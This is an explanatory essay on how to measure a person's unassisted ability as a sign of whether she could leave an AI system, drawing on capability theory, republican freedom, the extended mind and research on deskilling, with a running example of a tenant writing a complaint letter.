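# Unassisted ability as a measure of a person's exit options from AI

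## What unassisted ability measures and how it is tested

Unassisted ability is how well a person performs a task without AI or a comparable automated aid. Researchers study it because AI systems now do much of the writing, calculating, diagnosing and route-finding that people used to do themselves, and someone who stops doing a task may get worse at it or never learn it. Whether this matters depends partly on what the person could do if she wanted or had to manage without the system.

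A tenant, for example, wants to make a formal complaint because her landlord has left a leak unrepaired for four months. She describes the problem to an AI system, as she has for every official letter in the past two years. The system puts the dates in order, finds the clause of the tenancy agreement that covers repairs, names the remedy she can ask for and drafts the letter. She reads the draft and sends it. The arrangement works well, and nothing obliges her to keep using it.

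The system could become unavailable, though, because of an outage or because the company closes. If an outage falls on the day of a deadline, she needs another way to get her letter out in time. The provider could also change its terms, for instance by tripling the price or keeping copies of her correspondence, and she would then need an alternative she can live with for years. Or the system could keep working but give her advice she distrusts, such as to drop her claim for compensation and settle for the repair. This is probably the hardest case to deal with, because she has to know enough to doubt the advice and then needs a judgement about housing complaints that doesn't come from the system.

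Any way of getting the complaint written without her usual system is a fallback. She might write it herself, copy a template, ask a cousin who works in an office, go to a tenants' advice service or open an account with another AI company. An exit option is a more demanding thing: an alternative good enough that she can stop using the system without serious loss. If her own letter would run to five angry pages and leave out the date on which she first reported the leak, then writing it herself is a fallback but not an exit option. Her contract lets her cancel at any time, but that is a choice on paper. She has an effective choice, one she can carry out in practice, only if at least one of her fallbacks is good enough to serve as an exit option. (The economist Amartya Sen's notion of capability, the set of lives or activities a person could actually achieve, is the best-known version of this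 idea.)

Some of her fallbacks depend on other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a paper on AI assistants whose help to one person affects a bystander, distinguishes between whether an outcome is still reachable and whether the bystander can still reach it by her own actions. If only the cousin can write the letter, the complaint can still be made, but not by her alone. A measure of her own influence over outcomes would register that loss, while a measure of reachable outcomes would not.

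### Where the call for a measure comes from

Much of the demand for metrics comes from work on a slow loss of human influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's labour and thought, and that people lose this influence as AI replaces both, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They called for metrics to detect this process, such as AI's share of GDP counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether humans can understand it. These metrics all describe whole systems, and a country could do well or badly on them regardless of whether most of its tenants could write a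 complaint without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. For a single person, one can take the AI away and see what she can do, though most of the difficulty is in interpreting the result.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to individuals, using 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, but it measures situational disempowerment rather than ability. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic or her actions are misaligned with her values. The definition deliberately covers outcomes and not capacities. In one example, which is close to the tenant's case, someone short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to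 clear a forest, and the draft misstates her position. She counts as disempowered even though she could have written a faithful comment herself. A person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS does not count, because under this definition losing a skill disempowers someone only when the skill is integral to perceiving accurately, valuing authentically or acting on her values. The GPS example assumes that GPS is available and accurate, whereas the tenant's AI has an outage and gives her doubtful advice.

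A formal account of what she stands to lose comes from Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. In this model a person takes advice from an AI over many rounds. In each round she does what the advice directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise acts on a fallback that she formed without using the advice. Reliance then moves according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

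where $\eta$ is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. With $\eta$ constant at 0.10 and $\delta$ at 0.02, reliance climbs from zero towards $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, or about 0.83, without any message having forced anything. Oberman's illustration is a driver who asks for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. Being free to ignore advice, Oberman argues, is a property of one exchange, and the loss builds up over a relationship.

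The model defines the person's power as the best result she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything she could have done anyway, that guarantee never rises as $\varepsilon$ rises, and it can fall. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals what she could achieve with no adviser. The model treats what she could achieve with no adviser as a constant, which Oberman lists as a limitation because unassisted competence decays with disuse. A measure of unassisted ability would help to estimate this quantity but would not fully determine it, because what the tenant can achieve with no adviser may include phoning an advice service as well as writing the letter.

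### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The tenant may have written good letters at thirty and then deskilled, losing the ability through disuse after years of delegating them. Her son, who has had an AI system since school, may never have learned to write one because the system always did it for him. This failure to acquire a skill that should have formed is called never-skilling. Both terms are now common in medical education, where Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) define them this way in *AI as Teammate*. They add mis-skilling, the acquisition of a flawed skill that passes for real learning. For example, a person who had picked up a wrong rule about repair deadlines from AI drafts would write fluent, confident letters that were mistaken. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing all three terms.

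Deskilling mostly affects older people and never-skilling younger ones, but age is only a rough guide. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses "formed" and "still forming" to describe a person's skill in one domain at one time, so a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar software library is still forming her skill there. The tenant could likewise be practised at writing letters to her son's school but a beginner at housing complaints. The difference matters for testing, and also for remedies, because a refresher course assumes that the person has already learned the skill.

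### The withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, people who have used an aid perform a task without it. The test draws on a distinction Salomon, Perkins and Globerson made in *Partners in Cognition* (1991) between effects *with* a technology, which people obtain while working with it, and effects *of* it, which remain when they work without it. In a common version today, which *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes, researchers observe people before they have any AI, while they work with it, and after the researchers remove it.

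In a test, the tenant might get a page of facts about an invented dispute and forty-five minutes to write a letter without AI. Markers who do not know which candidates use AI would check whether each candidate states the events in order, cites the right obligation, asks for a definite remedy and sets a date for a reply. The dispute has to be new to her, or she could score well by remembering an old draft. Fan includes transfer to novel problems in the definition of unassisted capability, along with retention over time and performance without the tool.

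Usage data cannot replace a test of unassisted ability. Companies that run AI systems have records of millions of conversations, but Fan points out that these contain tasks, styles of interaction and outputs, not observations of what the same users can do alone. Controlled studies do observe this, in samples ranging from tens of people to about a thousand. Scores achieved with AI help cannot replace the test either. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a game experiment in which AI help raised people's scores while they had it, but afterwards their scores did not differ reliably from those of people who never had it.

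Suppose the tenant scores 60 out of 100 on her unaided letter. To interpret that score, we have to compare it with something, and the comparison we choose determines which question we can answer.

The obvious comparison is with her own earlier score. If she scored 75 before she began using AI, she has apparently lost 15 points. But scores also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as practice, forgetting, tiredness or familiarity with the test format. A comparison with the past can also miss never-skilling. If her son scores 20 at fifteen and 20 at twenty, his ability looks stable even though it should have improved.

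To detect this, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who never used AI. If his contemporaries without AI went from 20 to 55 over the same years, the comparison reveals the missing 35 points. But people who avoid AI may differ from people who use it in schooling, age, occupation or liking for the task. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning AI use at random, which a survey cannot do. As AI use spreads, people who never had it will also become harder to find and less typical.

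To tell whether she has an exit option, we need to compare her 60 with the score a complaint needs to get a proper answer, which neither comparison does. If that score is 50, she can leave the system even though she has lost 15 points. If it is 70, she cannot rely on her own writing, whether she lost the skill or never had it.

### The dependence gap and the missing tool

Another comparison is easy to make because it needs no earlier test or second group of people. A person's dependence gap is her assisted score minus her unassisted score on the same kind of task. A widening gap does not by itself show that her skill is fading.

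Suppose the tenant's letters score 70 with AI and 60 without it. Two years later, the AI is much better, and her letters score 95 with it and still 60 without it. The gap has grown from 10 to 35, although she writes as well without AI as before. The other rows below start from the same scores and show that the gap is a poor measure of her own ability.

| What happened over two years | Assisted score | Unassisted score | Dependence gap |
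|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved and her skill held steady | 70 → 95 | 60 → 60 | 10 → 35 |
| Her skill faded and the AI covered for it | 70 → 70 | 60 → 35 | 10 → 35 |
| The AI improved and she learned from it | 70 → 95 | 60 → 70 | 10 → 25 |
| Her skill faded and her assisted work fell with it | 70 → 50 | 60 → 40 | 10 → 10 |

The first two rows end with the same gap, although her unassisted score is unchanged in one and 25 points lower in the other. In the last row, her unassisted score has fallen 20 points and the gap has not changed. A national series of dependence gaps would probably rise every year whatever happened to people's skills, because AI systems are improving so fast. Anyone who wants to track unassisted ability should report the unassisted score itself.

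Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, give the general reason. When performance drops after someone removes an AI system, the person may have changed, or a useful tool may simply be missing. A man who takes off his reading glasses reads worse, and nobody infers that the glasses damaged his eyes. To find out whether the person has changed, their framework, which they call Residual Human States, compares the state in which one history of AI use leaves her with the state in which a different history would have left her:

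$$\Delta X^{\text{res}} = \Phi(X_0, \Gamma) - \Phi(X_0, \Gamma^c).$$

Here $X_0$ is the person at the start, $\Gamma$ is the history of use under study, $\Gamma^c$ is the comparison history, and $\Phi$ gives the state that each history produces. Since no one lives through both histories, researchers have to estimate the average difference between groups. The comparison history can include AI. For example, it could be a period with an AI tutor that gives hints, if the AI in the history under study gave answers.

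In the first row of the table the tenant's unassisted score stayed at 60. If similar people without AI rose from 60 to 66 over the same two years, because they kept writing letters, the residual effect on her is minus 6, even though she lost no skill. If they slipped to 54, it is plus 6. Most of a change in the difference between two groups can come from the comparison group, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found when they reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on correcting false beliefs about psychology. A personalised AI dialogue left people 36.6 points below those who had a neutral AI dialogue, on a 100-point scale of belief in the error. Two months later the difference was 20.8 points. Only 6 of the nearly 16 points of narrowing came from belief rebounding in the corrected group. The rest came from the neutral group, whose belief fell by almost 10 points with no correction.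 The exact split depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out. A study of skill that followed only the difference between users and non-users could similarly mistake a change in the non-users for a change in the users.

Besides competence, the state $X$ in the framework can include judgement, the tendency to rely on AI, absorbed biases, and how well a person monitors her own performance. The tenant might still be able to write a sound letter but no longer believe that she can. She would then pass the withdrawal test but stay with the system even on bad terms. Unassisted ability is one part of her position, and a test score measures it imperfectly.

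The dependence gap has some use because it estimates how much worse her letters would get on the day she left. That bears on what "serious loss" means in the definition of an exit option. If the landlord's complaints office answers any clear letter, her score of 60 serves her as well as it ever did. But if the office receives a thousand letters that score 95 and deals with the best ones first, a better AI has weakened her exit option although her skill has not changed. A test of her writing cannot show which is the case, because that depends on how complaints offices handle letters.

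Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose "governable dependence" as the aim, meaning dependence that people can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves the capacities the role still requires. They do not regard unaided performance as better in itself, and they leave open which capacities a role requires. There are at least three views on whether an ordinary person needs to be able to write a complaint unaided. The first is that her skill is part of her effective choice, so losing it leaves her with less choice even while the AI keeps working. The second is that access is what counts, so she is free to leave, however badly she writes, if she can turn to a different tool, provider or adviser on decent terms. The third is that trained groups, such as the staff of an advice service, should keep the skill in practice on everyone's behalf, so that most people can safely lose it.

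## The case for counting a person's own skill as part of effective choice

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen proposed judging how well off people are by what they manage to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel, as economists often do. He called these doings and beings functionings, and they include being well fed, getting to work and taking part in the life of the community. A person's capability includes both the functionings she achieves and those she could achieve but passes up. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, illustrate the difference with a man who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge how well he is doing, we need to know whether he preferred Poland, couldn't afford the trip or couldn't get a visa. Similarly, we need to know whether the tenant who sends AI drafts prefers them to her own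 letters or is unable to write one herself.

Two people can also own the same thing and get different amounts out of it. In an example from Basu and López-Calva, two people each have a bicycle, but one of them has a disability and can't ride as far. Writers on capability call whatever makes the difference a conversion factor. According to the Mail & Guardian, Wiebke Kuklys found that in British families with disabled members, difficulty converting money into a decent life contributes four or five times as much to deprivation as low income does. Skill is a conversion factor too, since a tenancy agreement is worth more to someone who can find the repairs clause in it.

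### Where skill enters Sen's formula

Sen put these ideas into a formula:

$$Q(X) = \{\, b : b = f(c(x)),\ f \in F,\ x \in X \,\}.$$

The bundle $x$ is a set of goods and services, such as the tenant's laptop, her tenancy agreement and her AI subscription. The function $c$ turns those goods into their useful characteristics, which are the same whoever owns the goods. For example, the agreement sets out who must repair a leak, and the AI system produces a draft in the right form. The function $f$ is one way of using these characteristics, and it turns them into $b$, the list of things she then manages to do or be. $F$ contains all the ways of using things that are open to her, and $X$ contains all the bundles she can get hold of. $Q(X)$ is her capability, the set of every $b$ she can reach by combining a bundle in $X$ with a way of using it in $F$.

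An AI system therefore belongs to $X$, and a skill belongs to $F$. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adapts the formula to AI and also treats the system as a commodity. It puts acquired skills, such as reading, among the person's own characteristics and keeps $F$ for the patterns of use she can choose. This difference does not matter here, because in both versions a person without the skill gets less from the same goods.

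Suppose the tenant and her son each have a laptop and the AI system, and neither has a cousin or an advice service to turn to. As before, she scores 60 unaided and he scores 20. A complaint needs a score of at least 50 to get a proper answer.

| | Best letter with the AI | Best letter without it | Proper answer still within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 95 | 60 | Yes |
| Son | 95 | 20 | No |

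If $X'$ is what remains of $X$ when the company withdraws the product, each of them loses whatever is in $Q(X)$ but not in $Q(X')$. The company has taken the same product from both, but she loses only the better letters while he loses the chance of an answer, a difference that comes entirely from $F$.

The table also shows a problem for the view that skill is part of choice. While the AI works, mother and son have the same capability for complaints. Skill determines how much of that capability remains once the AI is gone. This is a weaker claim than saying that losing the skill reduces a person's choice even while the AI is available.

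The simpler of two ways to defend the stronger claim within Sen's framework is to deny that the tenant and her son get the same results from the AI. If it advises dropping the claim for compensation, the tenant may know enough to see that this is bad advice, while her son will probably send the letter as it stands. Here skill adds to what a person can achieve with the tool. But this skill is somewhat different from the one a writing test measures, since someone could be good at spotting poor advice and slow at composing a letter.

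The other defence uses an argument by James Foster and Sen, which Basu and López-Calva restate. The ability to choose can itself be a functioning, so the same outcome can be a different achievement depending on what else the person could have had. The tenant sends an AI draft when she could have written her own letter, whereas her son sends one because he has no alternative, and this does seem to be a difference in their freedom. But it favours skill over other alternatives only if we value writing one's own letter apart from the result. Otherwise, a cousin who writes as well as the tenant would give the son the same options as his mother.

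London and Heidari add that a person has to take her skills as given at the moment of choice, but over longer periods her choices change them. An adult learns to read by repeating a pattern of use until it becomes a skill. By the same reasoning, a person who always describes the problem to an AI and sends the draft it produces is also choosing which skills she will have in ten years.

Their ethical conditions give this only limited weight. They count anything that modifies a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions as an interaction with her, so an AI system that eroded her skills would qualify. An interaction is impermissible if it leaves her with no way of living that meets a basic minimum in every fundamental capability, such as bodily health or practical reason. Smaller losses can be acceptable in return for a benefit if they don't obstruct her plans for her life. Losing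 the ability to read might put her below that minimum, but losing the ability to write a good complaint almost certainly would not.

### Achieving something by any means

The obvious objection is that Sen counts whatever a person can achieve, however she achieves it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused him of an "athletic" ideal in which people live well only through their own active effort. Sen replied that he had never intended this, and Pettit (2001) defends him in *Capability and Freedom*. One of Sen's examples is an unconscious patient whose doctors follow her known wish to avoid a treatment. She controls nothing at that moment, but Sen thinks the doctors are respecting her liberty because they do what she would have chosen.

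Sen has an example that is even closer to the case of AI, which Qizilbash reports in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. A disabled woman cannot leave her house without help. In one version nobody helps her, in another volunteers help her whenever she wants to go out, and in a third she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen says that she is free to move around with either the volunteers or the servants. An AI system that always writes the letter would seem to put the tenant in the same position as the woman with volunteers, and the tenant's own inability to write would make no difference.

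The objection is correct as a reading of Sen, so anyone who wants to count skill separately needs a further reason. The most promising one concerns the word "always". Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argued in *Disadvantage* (2007) that people need genuine opportunities for *secure* functionings. Someone who may well lose their job next month is worse off than someone with the same job and no such risk, even if both are still employed a year later. Part of the harm comes before any loss, because people at risk worry, spend effort protecting themselves and find it hard to plan.

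One way to add security to Sen's formula is to take a set $S$ of situations that a person has reason to prepare for and keep only what she can achieve in all of them:

$$Q_{\text{secure}} = \bigcap_{s \in S} Q(X_s),$$

where $X_s$ is what she can get hold of in situation $s$. Let $S$ contain an ordinary day and an outage on the day of a deadline. The tenant can now count on a letter that scores 60, and her son can count on one that scores 20. Their secure capability differs today, while the AI is working perfectly well for both of them. This is the claim that the plain formula could not support.

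But the reply supports counting skill less strongly than its defenders would want. Suppose an advice service writes letters to a standard of 80 and stays open during outages. Adding it to every $X_s$ raises both mother and son to 80, so the difference between them disappears. The mother's skill can also be unavailable. If she is in hospital when the deadline falls, $F$ has shrunk while $X$ is unchanged, and only other people or machines can help. Security is therefore a reason to have some fallback that doesn't fail at the same time as the AI. One's own skill is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on a network, a subscription or anyone's opening hours, but whether it is the best candidate depends on what else is available.

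Basu and López-Calva describe a measure of literacy, from work by Basu and Foster, that counts an illiterate person as partly deprived if she lives with someone literate and wholly deprived if she does not. Living with a reader helps her but does not make her literate. A person who has access to an AI system but no skill of her own could be treated the same way, and the dispute would then be about how much less that access should count than having the skill.

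### Power over someone who cannot leave

Pettit distinguishes the volunteers from the servants for another reason. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power. He and Sen agree that a prisoner who comes to like prison gets what he wants but isn't free, because he would not get out if he wanted to. Freedom therefore requires that a person would get her way whichever option she preferred. Pettit applies the same reasoning to other people's favour. If I counted as free when I got my way only as long as someone powerful was well disposed towards me, I could make myself free by learning to flatter him, which seems as absurd as becoming free by learning to like prison. Pettit's later example, which Qizilbash discusses, is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do nearly everything she likes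 but could withdraw his permission at any time.

Like the husband, a company that supplies AI can change what it allows at any time. How much this matters to the tenant depends on how easily she can leave. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett measures a person's dependence on a relationship by how much that person would lose by leaving it. If the tenant could manage alone by giving up ten evenings a year, the company can't impose anything on her that is worse than losing those evenings. If leaving would mean that her complaints went unanswered, she would put up with much more. On Pettit's account, the company's ability to exploit this already makes her less free, even if it never does so, though he allows that such dependence comes in degrees.

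*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) applies this account to AI in sectors such as healthcare and public administration. Maas argues that developers dominate users because developers make the important decisions, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and wider social structures make those decisions difficult to contest. Maas proposes changing how AI is designed, along with the legal and economic arrangements around it. A tenant who writes well can do without the system if the company treats her badly, but her skill gives her no say in what the system does while she uses it.

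The republican argument doesn't strictly require skill, as Sen's example of the servants shows. The woman whose servants have to obey her is free by Pettit's standard because she controls her helpers, even though she still can't leave the house unaided. A tenant with enforceable rights against her AI provider, or with three competing providers, could be in much the same position. Sen rejected the idea that the republican view should replace his own, because it puts the woman with volunteers in the same class as the woman with no help, although only the woman with no help is stuck at home. Qizilbash suggests that Sen's framework could distinguish volunteers from servants without becoming republican. If the woman loses her self-respect by relying on goodwill, she lacks a functioning that she would have with servants.

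Pettit's account supports counting skill most strongly where he describes how a person can be in control while others do the work. She does not have to direct every step if her helpers would lose their position when they stopped acting as she prefers, and if she would review the arrangement when its results no longer suited her. When the helper is an adviser, she therefore has to be able to notice bad advice. A tenant who can't tell a good settlement from a bad one will not dismiss an AI system that steers her towards bad ones, however many competitors it has. She could rely on an independent auditor or a consumer organisation to notice for her, but she would then need some reason to trust them. The republican argument therefore supports being able to judge the work more strongly than being able to produce it.

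In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or protest to try to change it (voice), and that protest carries more weight when they could credibly leave. If the tenant objects to the company keeping copies of her letters, the company has more reason to listen when she and many others could manage without it. A further problem is that she would presumably use the AI to write to the company as well.

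This argument gives a reason to want many people to have an exit option, but not a reason for any particular person to have one. If a fifth of the users could leave and the company can't tell which ones, it has to treat everyone fairly well, so people with no skill of their own benefit from the skill of others. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who remain lose their best advocates. If the most capable writers drop the AI system as soon as its terms get worse, the son and others like him are left with a company that hears fewer informed complaints. And as with security, a rival provider can make the threat to leave credible even if no user can write unaided.

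### Skills worth having even if the AI could never fail

If an AI system could not break down, its owner could not change its terms, and its advice was always sound, nobody would need a skill of their own as insurance. The arguments from security, from arbitrary power and from exit and voice would then give no reason to keep one up. A person might still think the tenant had lost something by never again working out a problem for herself.

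Ferdman (2025) defends this idea in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, starting from a theory that a good life consists partly in developing and using certain capacities well, such as the capacities to reason and know, to form moral and social relationships, to create, and to exert one's will. On this theory, the value of reaching the summit of Everest comes from climbing it, so someone who gets there by helicopter misses that value. Relying on flawless AI output would be like taking the helicopter.

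Ferdman does not apply this to every skill. Coding, like hunting and basket-weaving before it, may disappear without harm and leave time for something better. Ferdman worries about the core capacities, which people acquire slowly, by practising, making mistakes and learning from others who show them both how to do the thing and why it is worth doing. People's surroundings encourage some activities and discourage others. Ferdman calls an environment capacity-hostile when it gives people little encouragement to exercise the core capacities and discourages them from making up for it elsewhere. Systems that take over writing, searching, planning, navigating and deciding all at once might create such an environment, whereas a washing machine does not. One of Ferdman's examples is a scheduling app that sets out the day's tasks each morning, moves them when something overruns and tells the user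 when to take a break, so that she follows plans and no longer forms them.

The process can reinforce itself. People who have developed a capacity only shallowly don't see the point of developing it further, and once enough of them feel that way, beginners have nobody to learn from. Ferdman therefore thinks it is a mistake to tell individuals to resist by willpower, and that a society owes its members surroundings that encourage them to use their capacities.

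Whether AI assistants have this effect is an empirical question, and Ferdman mostly describes it conditionally. An assistant that takes over someone's planning but leaves her free to exercise the same capacities in other activities would not be capacity-hostile. For the tenant, drafting the letter is probably more like basket-weaving than a core capacity, while deciding what the landlord owes her and whether it is worth fighting for looks more like practical reasoning.

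Ferdman's argument also concerns a good life more than choice. Sen's formula counts in full what a person could do, even if she never does it. Ferdman holds that people don't develop their capacities through opportunities they never use, so their environment should encourage them to exercise those capacities, not merely permit it. If all of a country's citizens could reason well about their affairs but few did, the country would meet Sen's standard but not Ferdman's.

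*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference paper, ties the skills worth protecting more closely to choice. It observes that using a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner seems fine, while relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay seems wrong. It explains the difference by proposing that people should avoid losing fundamental skills, meaning those that make up individual or collective autonomy. In its account, these include general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills a community needs to reach and maintain democratic decisions, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition and making decisions based on values.

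The last of these is the weakest part of the proposal. People already ask AI systems for moral advice and act on it, and they can get out of practice at moral reasoning whether the system is reasoning or only producing text that looks like reasoning. A safer reason to protect moral judgement would be that a person's autonomy depends on it, which is the paper's general principle.

The paper defends its view with four arguments, which support skill in different ways. The case of an electromagnetic pulse, which could knock out electronics over a wide area, supports skill purely as insurance. It also favours a different list of skills, since routine work such as processing housing complaints would stop in such an emergency. The argument from unhealthy dependence could support skill either as insurance or for its own sake. If the dependence is unhealthy because the AI might fail or its owner might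 take advantage, skill is insurance, but if it is unhealthy in the way that an adult's inability to decide anything without his mother is unhealthy, it would remain so even with a perfect adviser. The argument from the human value of autonomy supports skill for its own sake, at least for the skills that autonomy consists in.

The fourth argument appeals to the right to an open future, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg developed for children. It holds that adults should not close off options that a child is entitled to choose between later. Never-skilling closes off such an option. If the tenant's son never learns to put a case in his own words, at thirty he can't choose between doing so and leaving it to an AI system, even if the system is faultless. This right therefore gives schools a reason to teach the skill before pupils rely on AI for it. The son's mother had the skill and let it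 lapse, so she has already had the choice that the right protects. Any reason for her to relearn it has to come from one of the other arguments.

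## The case for counting access to tools and providers instead

Anyone who uses a withdrawal test assumes that a person without her tools is the same thinker with less help. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave a reason to doubt this. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga thinks, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the written address guides his actions as a memory guides hers.

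If someone took away Otto's notebook and asked him for the address, he couldn't answer, but that would tell us little about what he knows on an ordinary day. Clark and Chalmers compare removing the external part of such a system to removing part of the brain, since competence drops in both cases. If they are right, questioning Otto without his notebook tests only part of him.

"The Extended Mind" also discusses something very close to unassisted ability, which it calls the Naked Mind, meaning the mental resources a person can bring to any task wherever she is. The paper grants that these resources are interesting in their own right but denies that they mark the limits of the mind, because what matters is whether a resource is generally there when the person needs it. Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, but it is still hers. By the same reasoning, an occasional outage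 would not show that an AI system is separate from its user.

### Does an AI system meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote it there because he had accepted it earlier. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. The tenant's use of her AI system has the first two features, at least for official letters. But the system gives her text she has never seen before, which she would be unwise to accept automatically.

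*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) therefore argues that generative AI fails the original conditions, and proposes a second kind of extension, adaptive extension, in which the user adjusts her trust to the system's reliability. Clark himself has found the original conditions too narrow for some newer technology. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025), White, Clark and colleagues concluded that these conditions fit poorly with smart homes and classrooms, which learn about people and act in the background without anyone deliberately using them.

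The third condition is a problem for anyone who uses the extended mind to argue against measuring personal skill. If the tenant accepts every draft without checking, there is a good case that the AI is part of how she thinks, but she has no protection when it advises her to drop her compensation claim. Checking the drafts protects her, but it requires judgement that the system doesn't supply, and a researcher could reasonably want to know how good that judgement is.

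Clark himself is more cautious than the objection requires. In 2025 he argued that generative AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep people's own thinking from getting worse when they delegate some of it. New Scientist reports that he considers handing mental work to technology neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people become vulnerable if online services become unavailable.

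Other philosophers hold that a notebook helps Otto think without being part of his mind. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023) describes the dispute as a stalemate, because both sides predict the same behaviour and no experiment can currently tell them apart. The case for counting access doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because even if the AI is only a tool, a score obtained without it describes a situation the tenant is rarely in.

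The thesis does affect who ought to act when access is at risk. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, applied this to AI tools that work closely with one user, and concluded that nobody should take such a tool away from a user just because she can no longer afford it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a similar demand without relying on the thesis. It argues that even if a system only supports someone's reasoning, a company that disrupts it owes her a justification in proportion to what she loses. On either argument, if the provider triples its price, the first remedy to consider is a duty on the company, with writing lessons for the tenant coming later, if at all.

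### Deciding what to keep in one's head

Psychologists use a less contentious term, offloading, for the same behaviour. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental effort a task requires. People do this when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a reminder on a phone.

People can be selective about what they offload. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* describes four experiments in which people learned pairs of words and could save some of them on a computer. During the memory test, they could use the saved pairs on half of the trials. They tended to save the hardest pairs, and they looked them up more when they were less confident of remembering. A test without the saved pairs would therefore remove help where people had planned on having it, and their low scores would partly reflect a sensible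 decision about what to learn.

The tenant may similarly have relied on the AI for repair deadlines because she could always ask, and she might learn them in an afternoon if she had to. Her unaided score understates what she could do with some notice, though it is still the right measure for a deadline that falls today.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold offer a notation that keeps these situations apart. They write $A[E]$ for a person $A$ working with a tool $E$, and $A[\varnothing]$ for the same person once the tool is gone. They call $E$ a cognitive extender if removing it costs her all of its benefit or more. If $s$ is her score and $s_0$ is what she scored before she ever had the tool, their definition comes to

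$$s(A[E]) - s(A[\varnothing]) \;\geq\; s(A[E]) - s_0.$$

Suppose the tenant's letters scored 75 before she used AI, and now score 95 with it and 60 without it. The tool added 20 points, but removing it would lower her score by 35. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the extra 15-point loss atrophy. If she had learned from the tool and now scored 85 alone, removing it would lower her score by only 10. The inequality would then fail, and they would say she had internalised some of what the tool does.

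Nobody can detect atrophy in this sense without an unassisted score, which is a problem for anyone who cites the extended mind as a reason not to test people alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept the extended mind thesis but still think the safety problem lies in unassisted ability, $A[\varnothing]$. They recommend that developers make extenders removable without disabling the user, and that certifiers check what happens when an extender changes or stops working.

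They leave open whether examinations should allow the tools, and suggest that removing them might be unethical. Hernández-Orallo's later paper, *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, proposes judging people by what they contribute to the human-machine teams they will work in. For example, suppose the AI writes a letter that scores 85 when it has only the tenancy agreement, and 95 when either the tenant or her son supplies the facts of the leak. Each contributes 10 points, although she scores 60 alone and he scores 20. The method would give them different scores only if the test included some drafts with bad advice, which she might catch and he might not.

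*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares testing an AI model without its usual tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down. This is a good criticism of tests that claim to measure intelligence, but it is weaker against a test of exit options, because someone who might lose access to a tool has a reason to find out what she can do without it.

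### People already depend on others for almost everything

Almost nobody can make their own clothes or medicines. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that even a labourer's rough woollen coat took the combined work of many people. We don't usually think a man is less free because he can't weave. He can buy a coat from any of several shops, and if one treats him badly he can go to another. Keeping up the skill of weaving as a precaution would take time he could spend on something he does better or enjoys more.

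The same could be true of letters. The tenant would then have an effective choice as long as she could switch to something good enough, even if she couldn't write well herself. The right switch would depend on the problem. If her provider triples its price, she can move to a competitor. If it keeps copies of her correspondence, she could run an open-weight model (an AI model that its developer has published for anyone to download) on her own laptop, so that the letters never leave it. If she distrusts the advice to drop her compensation claim, she can ask a housing adviser.

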